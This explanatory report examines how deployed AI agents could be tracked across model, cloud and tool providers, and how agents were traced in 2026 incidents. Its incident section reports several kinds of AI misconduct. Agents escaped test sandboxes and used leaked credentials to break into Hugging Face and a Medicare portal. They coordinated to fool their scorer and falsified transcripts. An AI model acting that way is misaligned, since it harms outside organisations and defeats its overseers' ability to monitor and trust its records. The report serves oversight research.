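# Tracking deployed AI agents across providers: identification, incident reporting and data fusion

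## What is a shared monitoring picture of AI agents, and does one exist?

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a payment service, with limited human supervision. A shared monitoring picture would be a continuously updated common record of which agents are active, where they run, what they are doing and how certain each entry is. Air traffic controllers use this kind of record to track aircraft. It is harder to build for agents, partly because a single agent usually runs on several companies' equipment and software, and each company sees only its own part.

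### One task, four organisations

Suppose an airline cancels a flight, and a travel agency uses an AI agent to get its customers new seats. The agency is the deployer, the party that sets the agent to work and is responsible for it. The agent's decisions come from a model, a trained program that takes in text and produces text. The agency accesses the model over the internet from the company that built it. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, runs its steps and can record them. The agency runs the harness on a server it rents from a cloud company. To get the seats, the agent uses the airline's booking system as a tool. The model company, the cloud company and the airline are all providers, because each supplies something the agent relies on.

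The harness sends the model the instruction and a list of tools. The model returns text requesting a search for seats, and the harness runs the search, adds the results to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message that the job is finished. In the simplest arrangement, the model keeps nothing between calls, so the harness's files hold whatever makes this "the same agent" from minute to minute.

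If forty passengers are stranded, the agency might start forty copies of the agent. Each running copy is an instance, with its own context (the text it has built up so far), memory and permissions. If a server fails, software at the cloud company may restart an instance on another machine. If the model is slow, the agency may switch all forty instances to a rival company's model. The first model company can then no longer observe them, while the airline notices no change. One instance emails a small hotel to ask for a late check-in. The owner, who has no contract with anyone in this chain, assumes a person wrote the message.

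Most of this vocabulary matches that of *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), though that paper calls the harness "scaffolding" and uses "deployer" differently. There, the deployer is the company that operates an AI system and serves it to users, and the travel agency would be a user. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) explains that in the EU's AI Act, a deployer is whoever uses an AI system under their own authority, which includes the travel agency. "Service operator" is the clearer name for the company that Chan and colleagues call the deployer.

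### The picture that air traffic controllers share

A common operational picture is a single view of a situation shared by everyone working on it. *Guidance Material on Issues to Be Considered in ATC Multi-Sensor Fusion Processing* (2008), from the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, describes how air traffic control developed one in steps. At first, a controller's screen displayed data from one radar. Later systems divided the airspace into boxes and displayed data from whichever radar detected best in each box. Engineers then merged data from overlapping radars, and later from different kinds of sensors, into one track for each aircraft. A track is the system's record of one presumed aircraft. The American version, which the FAA (2015) calls FUSION, shows controllers one target per aircraft, whatever mix of sensors supplies the data. According to FAA slides, the reason for merging is that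 a merged track generally starts sooner and updates more often than any single sensor would allow.

Each entry in such a list has a position, an identity and an age. EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, specifies a format for airport surfaces with separate fields for the track number, the target's identification and the time since the last updates. Many people can read the same list. International Airport Review's *Airspace surveillance systems* describes ARTAS, a European tracker whose identical units act as one region-wide system and distribute the traffic picture to users.

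The sensors vary widely in quality. Primary radar detects anything that reflects its signal, including birds, weather and road vehicles, and can't identify what it detects. Newer secondary radar sends a query to the aircraft's transponder, which replies with a unique 24-bit address. With a system called ADS-B, the aircraft broadcasts its satellite-derived position about once a second, compared with once every 5 to 12 seconds for radar. The tracking system has to match each incoming report to the track it updates. According to ICAO, the 24-bit address allows this match to be made with very high confidence. An older identity code is less reliable because overlapping signals can corrupt it, and primary radar reports can be matched only by position. Errors still occur, and buyers of these systems set limits on split tracks (one aircraft with two entries), swapped tracks and ghost tracks (entries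 with no real aircraft).

Physical limits also make false reports about aircraft easier to catch. If a report puts an aircraft 25 miles from where it was half a second ago, software can reject it as false. Software can't check agents this way, because an instance can normally stop in one data centre and continue in another seconds later, and one instance can become forty. An agent's "position" also has to mean the account it runs under, the server it runs on and the tool it is using. An invented entry for the travel agency might read: instance 17, running at the cloud company, using the airline's booking system, last report four seconds old, 90 per cent likely to be the instance labelled 17 in an earlier report.

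### Who sees what of an agent today

No single company could fill in that line alone. Chan and colleagues write that a service operator generally has access to all of an agent's outputs, and in principle to its inputs, while a tool provider knows only what reaches its own service. The table applies this to the travel agency, which runs its own harness. The table's entries follow from how the parts connect, and a contract could widen or narrow any of them.

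| Observer | Can see and record | Cannot ordinarily see |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text sent to the model and text returned, including requests for tools; the customer's account; times and volumes | Whether the harness carried out a request; steps that run on another company's model; consequences that nobody feeds back to the model |
| Cloud host | The customer's account, machines in use, running time, computing consumed, network connections | The goal; the content of encrypted traffic; whether a program is an agent at all |
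| Tool or website (the airline) | Requests to its own service, the account behind them, the results it returned | The instruction behind a request; what the agent does elsewhere; whether a visitor is an agent, if it uses the site as a person would |
| Deployer (the agency) | Its own instruction and every step that the harness logs | The model's inner workings; what providers do with its data; agents that staff run on personal accounts |
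| Affected third party (the hotel owner) | The message, or the damage | Whether an agent was involved, whose it was and whom to tell |

The bottom row is the emptiest. Chan points out in *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog summary of the 2024 paper, that people who deal with an agent might not know they are doing so. The other rows overstate what exists, because a company that can see something may keep no record of it. Some business customers buy access to models on terms that rule out logging, and Chan and colleagues mention one such arrangement at Google under which the company still kept logs for 72 hours. Agents can also start other agents, and in 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when an agent had done so.

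### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues assess three measures that would give companies and regulators a better view of AI agents. One of them, the agent identifier, is a mark on an agent's outputs that shows an agent is involved and, in stricter versions, which one. It could be an extra header line on a request to an airline, or a watermark on an image. The identifier could also come with what they call an agent card, which would list earlier incidents, the agent's permissions and whether another agent started it.

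Real-time monitoring means checking an agent's activity as it happens, mostly by software, and flagging or stopping anything that breaks a rule. It doesn't need a stored log, so it suits customers who refuse one. It works best on clear rules, such as spending caps or limits on tools, because the checker has to decide immediately. Some problems only appear across many agents. For example, a vast number of agents moving money quickly could overload a market or a server, even though one agent doing so may be harmless. A monitor would need identifiers to work out which agents took part.

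Activity logs store selected inputs and outputs so that investigators can trace a harm to its source. The logs may have to outlast the agent by a long time, because harm can surface late and a user can start a new agent with the old one's memory. Chan and colleagues note that someone would then have to combine the two agents' logs. A shared monitoring picture poses the same problem on a larger scale.

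In a centralised deployment, the service operator can attach an identifier to the agent, monitor it and keep logs, because the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the operator's systems. Chan and colleagues judged in 2024 that such operators probably accounted for a substantial fraction of agent activity, because people could get the most capable models only through them. But a user can also run an open model on private hardware or a rented cloud server, or assemble an agent from several companies' systems. No single service operator then handles all the inputs and outputs, so the user would have to attach the identifier, run the monitor and keep the logs, which a user with bad intentions won't do.

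Chan and colleagues look for substitutes further down the supply chain. Cloud companies could watch for customers whose computing use suggests a large fleet of agents, and ask them for proof that they have visibility measures in place. This would miss small deployments. Tool providers, such as banks, could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted source. An agent could evade a bank's rule by using the ordinary website and imitating a person, though many developers would probably still prefer the more convenient official interface. Because a handful of companies dominates cloud computing, monitoring their customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Restricting access to tools might tie users to whichever agents the providers of useful tools accept. Chan and colleagues call for more work on the measures and on how to limit the harm, rather than immediate adoption.

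The main limitation for a shared picture is that these measures mostly give each company more information about its own part. The paper's clearest example of joining two parts is a lookup of a single agent after a complaint. A regulator hears of a financial scam, matches the identifier on the transactions to an agent card, and asks the service operator to investigate or shut the agent down.

### What practitioners say they lack

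*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic account of the obstacles. It comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the American standards institute NIST, and draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The workshops brought together 33 specialists from federal agencies, 26 from universities, civil society and industry, and 157 people at a larger session of NIST's AI Consortium. Two reviewers sorted the participants' contributions into six kinds of monitoring, from checking whether a system still works to tracking its large-scale effects, and listed gaps, barriers and open questions.

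One gap common to all six kinds is an "immature information sharing ecosystem". Participants asked what companies should report up and down the supply chain, and under what circumstances. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work that found model developers do not know how customers use their models unless a company further down the chain monitors the use and passes the information back. Activity logs may contain personal data that privacy law bars a company from sharing without consent, and contracts with business customers may prevent it from sharing the rest. Participants also saw little incentive to report incidents.

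There is also a technical barrier. The logs of a system that runs on many machines are stored in many places, and because messages take time to arrive, nobody can record the state of every agent at the same instant. Even companies that wanted to share everything would be combining observations from slightly different moments, so the age field in the air traffic format would matter for agents too.

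This evidence is qualitative. The organisers worked from notes and shared documents rather than recordings, the literature search stopped in June 2025, and the list of obstacles does not show how often each one causes problems. The findings are still good evidence of what practitioners felt they were missing in the spring of 2025. Rao and colleagues limited their scope, "for tractability", to single AI systems and the components they interact with directly. They left out monitoring of the wider ecosystem, such as measuring adoption. That would seem to exclude a running count of agents across companies, but complaints about sharing still came up.

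### Does a shared picture exist?

None of these works describes a system in operation that joins the records of model companies, clouds and tool providers into one current list of agents. They describe partial views, each inside a single company, and some proposals for linking them. This doesn't prove that nobody has built such a system. None of the works surveyed the field for one, and they would miss a private exchange between companies or anything that started after June 2026, the date of the latest events that Gardhouse and colleagues cite.

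Combined monitoring pictures do exist in other fields, where regulators collect the data themselves. Chan and colleagues point to the US futures regulator, the CFTC, which collects identifying information on traders above a certain size to add up their activity across accounts and brokers.

Gardhouse and colleagues want to move toward a shared monitoring picture of agents. They describe a "many-hands problem", in which several parties shape what an agent does and none has a complete view of the risks. They argue that when agents with different owners interact, an effective response needs information about the whole ecosystem that no single actor can obtain. They would start by pooling the information companies already collect under the AI Act, either in the EU AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, or in another central body.

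It is doubtful that this would go far, given their own description of the Act. The Act relies largely on reporting before a product reaches the market, and companies can generally meet their later duties with periodic reports. Pooling these documents would produce something like an aircraft registry, which lists planes and their owners but not the planes' current locations. The firms whose tools agents use are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so the airline's side of the rebooking would probably be missing too.

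## How were stray agents traced in the incidents of 2026?

In 2026, AI agents built on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' systems, and investigators had to work out afterwards what had happened and whose agents were responsible. The agents were being tested, being trained or doing internal research. None was working for a customer, and some lacked the safeguards of the public versions.

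Five facts show how well the tracing went: when the agents acted, who noticed first, which records revealed it, when someone identified the operator, and when the affected party found out. The table gives the main dates. Its last row is a 2025 espionage campaign, included for comparison because attackers ran those agents.

| Case | Agents acted | First to notice, and from what | Operator identified | Affected party told | Delay |
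|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, a host of AI models and datasets | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July, from its own security alerts | 20 July | Knew of the break-in already; learned of OpenAI's role on 20 July | 9 days from break-in to identification |
| Medicare statistics portal, Australia | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August, from a review of old runs | By 12 August, inside OpenAI | 10 September | 83 days from break-in to notice |
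| DSEwiki, a German software wiki | For weeks, including June | The wiki's moderators, who were deleting pages in June | 4 September, publicly | OpenAI acknowledged it publicly on 5 September | Over nine weeks from the first deletions to public identification |
| Three organisations reached in Anthropic's tests | From April | – | – | Public disclosure on 30 July | About three months or more in the earliest case |
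| GTG-1002 espionage campaign | 2025 | Anthropic, in mid-September 2025, from activity on its accounts | During a ten-day investigation | During the same ten days | About ten days from detection |

### The Hugging Face break-in

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure*, published on 16 July 2026, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of the company's production systems over a weekend. The company's security software, which uses a language model to sort alerts, flagged the break-in. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but those refused to process real attack data, so they switched to an open model on their own machines. They used AI agents to go through more than 17,000 logged events and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. When the disclosure was published, the company had reported the break-in to law enforcement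 but didn't know which model had powered it.

The agents were OpenAI's. In its technical report of August 2026, OpenAI says it was testing two models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, and the other was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have kept it off the open internet. Some agents got out through a service that supplied software packages. They found login credentials that other people had left exposed online and used them to get into Hugging Face.

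OpenAI let two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), estimates that about 1,200 agents found one another on an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them.

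The operator's records were much better evidence than Hugging Face's of how many agents took part and why. Hugging Face's investigators described a single agent framework working through many short-lived sandboxes. Their later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions recovered from logs in a code sandbox that the agent had used. The investigators inferred that the agent was trying to steal the solutions to its test. But Wijk and colleagues, who had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

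### How OpenAI and Hugging Face made the match

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, the day after the disclosure, but only as a customer asking whether the break-in had affected its data. On 19 July an OpenAI security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, and staff traced it to an ExploitGym run. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at a third company. They contacted Hugging Face about the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's own investigation had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. The two companies were evidently investigating the same incident, and OpenAI (2026) announced this on 21 July.

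Shared records could have shortened the three days between OpenAI's first message and the match. Comparing server names and storage accounts might have been enough to make the match, although OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found those clues. An earlier match wouldn't have prevented the break-in, which was over by 13 July, but it might have limited the damage at OpenAI, where the tests were still running. On 19 July, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's computing clusters.

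The logs also contained stolen credentials, which was a good reason not to circulate them freely. Hugging Face used its own machines for the analysis, and counted it as an advantage that no credentials left its environment. Any shared record would need a way to compare such clues without revealing working credentials.

### Warnings that OpenAI already had

The longer delay was inside OpenAI. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported suspicious network activity in the research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation and saw that agents were using the package service as a message board, but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents overloaded the service and it went down. Staff investigating the next day found that someone or something had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, rebuilt it with tighter restrictions and allowed the tests to resume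 on 7 July. The managers responsible for incident response still didn't understand that agents were communicating with one another, or why it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

Another company's records would have added little here, because OpenAI had seen the activity and knew which evaluation it came from. The failure was in deciding what the alerts meant and who needed to know. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its current monitoring, which checks the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

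An incident in May is a better argument for sharing records. During an unrelated run, OpenAI's agents used exposed credentials belonging to Hugging Face users to create material on the site. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. OpenAI's systems had logged the traffic, and Hugging Face hosted the material. Anyone comparing the two records could have noticed an OpenAI research system writing under strangers' accounts more than six weeks before the July attack. It is less certain that anyone would have picked this out from the site's ordinary traffic.

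### Gaps in the operator's own records

The evidence was still incomplete after the companies made the match. Wijk and colleagues believe they had records of slightly over 90 per cent of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July. Restarts of the agents' environments apparently removed some of the rest, and some transcripts ended early. The investigators also had to reconstruct the timestamps in their charts.

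Some of the records were false. The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they experimented with making a transcript show a different action from the one they had taken. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in over 7 per cent of the transcripts, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. They saw no sign that any agent had later erased the evidence of its actions, but they couldn't rule it out. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material, including agents built on one of the two models under investigation, and those agents made mistakes.

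Besides saving time, sharing records can expose falsified entries, because an agent that can alter its operator's log may have no access to the log at another company. Comparing the two logs would only cover actions that reached the other company, and much of what happened on the message board never did.

On 28 July, fifteen days after the last actions against Hugging Face, OpenAI said that its models had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and that it would continue notifying the services' owners. Account owners have difficulty monitoring their accounts for use by others, and the logins would have looked valid to the services. A shared list of compromised accounts could have saved time once somebody had recognised the activity as an agent's.

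### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, the victim did not notice the break-in. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending was looking for figures on Australian government websites when it got into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline built from documents tabled in the Australian parliament, dates the break-in to between 4 and 5 a.m. Australian Eastern time on 19 June.

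Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* gives the date as 18 June, which it still was in the United States. The delay from then until 10 September, the Australian date of OpenAI's email, appears to be 84 days, but it is 83 days when both dates use the same time zone.

OpenAI found the incident in a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which it had started after the Hugging Face attack, and had documented it internally by 12 August. This first stage therefore took up to 54 days. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, might have had traces in its server logs, but nobody there had raised an alarm. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.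 Sharing the two sets of logs would have helped only if a person or program had been looking for a suspicious visit.

For the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach but had not told the agency. Kwon said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but now thought it better to notify people with partial information. A shared record with automatic entries could have removed this delay, but if entries were voluntary, OpenAI could have waited just as long before adding one.

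OpenAI sent the email to an address for cybersecurity tips from the public, where staff saw it almost 36 hours later. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, nine days after the email. An agreed contact point would have shortened the delay, but staff would still have needed to check the claim before acting.

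Information Age reports that OpenAI was using around 7,000 dedicated graphics processors to search about 50 petabytes of data for earlier incidents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide. Australian ministers first described contacts with three other government websites as apparently normal, but OpenAI later confirmed that agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state sites.

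### The wiki that outsiders investigated

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another case, in which outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by AI agents on DSEwiki, a German site for software developers. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Moderators had deleted many of the new pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the edit history. According to Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), the agents were apparently working on a test of web research, and they used the wiki to exchange messages.

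The site's moderators were deleting pages in June, so they had noticed that something was wrong. They could also have read the operator's name, since the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), in a letter about the incident, describes agents "identifying themselves as OpenAI". According to the same letter, agents may also have impersonated the site's administrators, so a name in a post is weak evidence on its own. The moderators would have needed OpenAI, or someone with access to its records, to confirm it.

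A shared place to report strange activity could have put the moderators in touch with OpenAI in June, though the researchers suspect that OpenAI already knew. Fortune (2026) reports that the posts stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from web addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers took as a sign that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. If so, OpenAI had probably identified its agents long before the researchers published on 4 September, and the remaining problem was late disclosure. The company acknowledged the episode the next day. Researchers also reported that the agents had reached at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026).

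### Other companies' tests

OpenAI's cases are the best documented, but other developers have had them too. In *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, Anadolu Agency (2026) reported Anthropic's disclosure that three of its models had got into real organisations' systems during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. One model had published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems. The owners of those systems could have helped show how far the package had spread, because a developer's test logs may not cover what happens after other people's machines download it. Anthropic later told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites.

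The evidence on Google's Gemini is much thinner. An article on the Ukrainian news site bzh.life, *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, mentions in passing that a Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The article doesn't give the date of discovery or identify who noticed, so readers cannot tell whether shared records would have made a difference.

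In its incident report on cyber testing, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about one run in twelve. The count is useful because it includes the runs in which nothing went wrong, but a rate from deliberately difficult security tests can't be applied to agents in ordinary use. The institute was examining its own runs, so it didn't have to identify an unknown operator. Shared records would have helped mainly in tracing any effects on systems outside the test.

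### When the operator is hiding

In all of these cases the developer could search its own logs and, once it recognised its agent, contact the people affected, but attackers won't do this. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002, and believes the Chinese state sponsors, used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic detected suspicious activity in mid-September 2025 and over the next ten days banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities.

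Anthropic could do this because the attackers were using a model that it hosted. Combining its records with those of the targets might have revealed sooner that separate break-ins belonged to one campaign. The combined records wouldn't necessarily have shown who was behind the accounts. Anthropic's attribution to a state is a judgement about a group, so it is harder to check than OpenAI's recognition of its own server. In a case reported in 2026, the attackers who used agents against Taiwan's government had the same reason to stay hidden.

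Attackers sometimes leave the records behind. *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies* describes a machine on which investigators found more than 1,000 session logs from Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents. The logs included the attacker's instructions and the tools the agents had used. The account is unsigned, which makes it weaker evidence than a signed report from the investigators, but it illustrates how much tracing can depend on an operator's carelessness.

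If an attacker runs an open model on private or stolen machines, no model company has an account to ban. Hugging Face considered this possibility in July, when it couldn't tell whether its intruder was using a hosted model or an open one. Shared records from cloud companies and victims could still link the machines and accounts involved. These records might let someone block the agents earlier, even while the person running them remained unknown.

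## What counts as one agent, and how many are running?

Hugging Face described its intruder as a single agent framework, but about 700 agents were involved according to the account based on OpenAI's transcripts. Both descriptions can be correct, because one framework can run many instances. A count of agents in use means little unless readers know what was counted, and most published figures are counts of something other than running agents.

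### Why copying breaks ordinary counting

An agent combines a model, a harness and a stored history, and an operator can copy or replace any of them while the work continues. Agents are therefore harder to count than aircraft, which a registry can count once because each stays the same aircraft from factory to scrapyard.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a story set in 2030. A user lets an AI assistant speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, which work with another company's model and a group of small open models. Three months later, the FBI arrives because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open models' instances no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent that approved the connection. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the assistant and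 its copies are one agent or eighteen, and whether the other companies' models should be counted with them.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives a working definition of an instance as a user together with a history of interaction, so one chat session is one instance. If someone copies the history and continues it in two directions, there are two instances, because neither affects the other unless they communicate or change something they share, such as a bank account. By this rule, asking a chatbot to regenerate an answer creates a new instance. Merging two instances creates a third, since the originals can keep running. Chan and colleagues also propose that an instance that restarts from its saved history should keep its identifier, because its earlier incidents may still help others judge how it will behave.

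A change of model is harder to handle. The label that Chan and colleagues propose combines a code for the system with a code for the instance, and the system's code changes when the model does. If the travel agency switched its forty instances to a rival's model at midday, the day's list would have eighty labels, although no more than forty instances ran at once.

Arbel and colleagues want the law to divide AI agents by their goals. They argue that courts will need to penalise agents directly, because the people who use them can't supervise everything they do. They compare agents to a pair of twins. If each twin cares only about herself, punishing one for the other's fraud won't deter the culprit. If both want the same outcome and don't mind who achieves it, the court has to treat them as one, because otherwise the twin who faces the penalty can hand her assets to her sister. The number of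 agents would then depend on the instances' goals, which nobody can observe directly. They acknowledge that two instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals.

They would avoid the problem by registering companies that people own and AI agents run. They expect the agents in charge to share control only with agents that have the same goals, since a mistake would lose the company money and computing power. They offer a simulation in which language models respond to legal incentives, but this only weakly supports a prediction about how whole companies would organise themselves. A monitoring system can count instances without knowing their goals, because a harness can log when each one starts and stops.

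### One fleet, five counts

Suppose a company starts a coordinating agent, which starts 40 sub-agents. The coordinator and 30 of the sub-agents use a model from Provider A, and the other 10 use a model from Provider B. An hour later the company updates its servers, and all 41 agents stop and resume from their saved histories. The table shows how many agents the company has, depending on what counts as one agent.

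| Unit | Question it answers | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Deployer: the party that set the agents to work | Who is responsible, and whom should a victim contact? | 1 |
| System: a model with the software that runs it | Which agents share a design, so that one safety test may apply to all of them? | 2, or 1 if the company sells the whole fleet as one product |
| Model: the trained program | Which agents might fail together because of the same flaw? | 2 |
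| Instance: one running copy | How many agents are acting now, and which one should someone stop? | 41 at once |
| Session: one uninterrupted run of an instance | Which logs cover an event, and how often do agents start? | 82 in total |

Provider A serves 31 of the instances and Provider B serves ten. The two counts add up to the total of 41 instances only because no instance used both models. If five of Provider B's ten had started on Provider A's model and then switched, Provider A would have served 36, and the counts would add up to 46.

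Even the counts of 31 and ten are right only if the providers can tell instances apart. If a provider treats each resumed run as a new agent, the counts become 62 and 20. If the company's harness stores the histories and sends every request through one account, a provider may see only one customer making many requests.

### Lineage

Lineage is the record of which instance was copied from or started by which other. In the example, it would cover 82 sessions and the 81 links between them. Forty run from the coordinator to the sub-agents it started, and the other 41 run from stopped sessions to the sessions that resumed them. An investigator could follow the links back from any session to the coordinator's first session, and from there to the company. Someone counting instances could treat each stopped session and the one that resumed it as a single instance and get 41.

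If the ten links between the coordinator and Provider B's sub-agents are missing, the record breaks into eleven groups. Ten of them look like independent agents with no known origin. The number of instances is still right, but an investigator who found one misbehaving sub-agent at Provider B could not trace it to the other 40 agents.

Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent's identifier should link to its ancestors and descendants. In one of their scenarios, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates sub-agents through several companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's identifier, and the police follow the links to the original agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might find both anyway by tracing internet addresses, so the links might only save time.

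Users can easily break the links. They can paste an old conversation into a new instance instead of using the company's reload function. They can also write a program that combines the outputs of two hosted instances, and the hosts wouldn't know that a new, composite agent existed. A company could look for similarities between the inputs of one user's instances, but Chan and colleagues consider this invasive and perhaps suitable only where the stakes are high.

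### Counting tools

The available statistics count tools, products, text and web requests instead of instances. The largest study of tools covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard released in November 2024 for connecting AI agents to tools. A developer packages one or more tools in a small program called an MCP server, and any agent that supports the protocol can use them.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools published between November 2024 and February 2026. Stein searched GitHub and Smithery, a registry of MCP servers, and found 73,338 possible servers. Stein then removed duplicates, entries with no GitHub stars, and entries that a language model judged not to be working servers with clearly described tools, which left 19,388 servers. The number of tools grew from about 4,900 in January 2025 to about 177,000 in February 2026, and monthly downloads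 grew from about 80,000 to 14 million.

The study tells us more about what agents can do than about how many there are. Software development and other computing work accounted for 67 per cent of the tools and 90 per cent of server downloads. Tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending money, rose from 27 to 65 per cent of downloads over the sixteen months. A language model classified the tools, and human checkers agreed with it 81 per cent of the time on whether a tool acts, reads data or analyses it.

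Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and these count installations rather than uses. If the travel agency installed a booking tool once and ran forty instances from that installation, the count would rise by one. If it set up a fresh machine for each instance, the count could rise by forty, and by another forty after a restart. The figures also leave out tools that run on a remote server and copies that a company keeps in its own store. On one of the two download sites, thirteen servers account for 79.3 per cent of downloads, so a change in how developers install a few popular tools could shift the overall trend.

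Stein compares public tool data with three other ways of monitoring agents. Searching news, job advertisements and company websites can also give early warning, but the details are patchy. Interviews and surveys of regulated companies can uncover private, high-stakes uses, though they are expensive and may arrive a year late. Usage data from model and agent providers has the widest coverage and can link activity to groups of users, but researchers need the companies' permission to see it, and Stein thinks providers probably don't monitor the highest-stakes uses. These comparisons are Stein's judgement, supported by examples. For instance, a tool that gives agents a wallet at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, appeared on GitHub in January 2025. An official version followed in April, and Coinbase announced an agent wallet on its website in mid-2025.

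The tool data is most useful for early warning. In a trial with the UK's financial authorities, Stein found that the number of servers able to make payments had risen from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A regulator could reasonably start asking banks questions on that evidence, without knowing how many agents had made a payment. The method would stop working if agents began to write their own tools as they needed them. Over the same period, the share of new servers showing signs of AI help in their first month rose from 6 to 62 per cent.

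### Counting products and deployers

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agent products that were available at the end of 2025, chosen from 95 candidates. To be included, a product had to be able to pursue a broad goal with little supervision, change things outside the conversation and handle many kinds of task. It also needed a substantial number of online searches or GitHub stars, or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or had joined one of several industry groups or safety agreements. The index leaves out companies' internal agents, early releases and agents built for a single field, so OpenAI's internal research agent, which got into the Medicare portal, would not have qualified.

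An index of AI agents can shrink while the number of agents grows. According to Stein, the previous edition covered 67 systems. The new edition covers fewer because Staufer and colleagues chose to study each product in more depth. Another list they consulted has more than 600 entries. Each product may have one running instance or millions.

The index does help explain why other counts are difficult. Nine of the 30 products let customers choose between models from different providers, so the number of products using a model is weak evidence of that model's share of instances. Twelve either give customers no way to monitor usage or only notify them when they reach a limit. These findings come from public documents, product demonstrations and companies' replies, and developers commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries.

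One way to count deployers is to survey companies. Staufer and colleagues cite a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, in which 62 per cent of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That figure counts a company with a single pilot project the same as one with thousands of instances.

### Usage and web traffic

Provider data comes closer to measuring activity, but each dataset has its own unit. Stein compares several of them. OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, counts tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. Programming accounted for 58 per cent of its tokens between May and November 2025, and requests involving tools reached about 15 per cent by late 2025. Computing and mathematical work made up 51.7 per cent of usage on Anthropic's service for developers in November 2025. The same kind of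 work made up 30.4 per cent of queries on Comet, an agent Perplexity built into a web browser, between July and October 2025.

These shares can't be combined into a total, because one long job may use more tokens than a thousand short ones. Counts of people don't help much either. Cloudflare's *Content Independence Day, one year on*, published in 2026, puts the number of regular users of generative AI at 2.5 billion, but many of them may never have run an agent.

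Many recent claims that agents have taken over the web rely on figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for a large number of websites. IBM's *The web's top user?* reports that bots made 57.6 per cent of web requests in Cloudflare's data in June 2026, and people made the rest. A bot is any program that visits websites, including search engines' crawlers. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), ordinary bots overtook people more than a decade ago, and Cloudflare's chief executive was talking about systems that search the web when someone asks a chatbot a question. One such question can trigger visits to hundreds of sites. Cloudflare's figures still count requests rather than agents, as does the chart of page requests by type of visitor on its *AI Insights* page.

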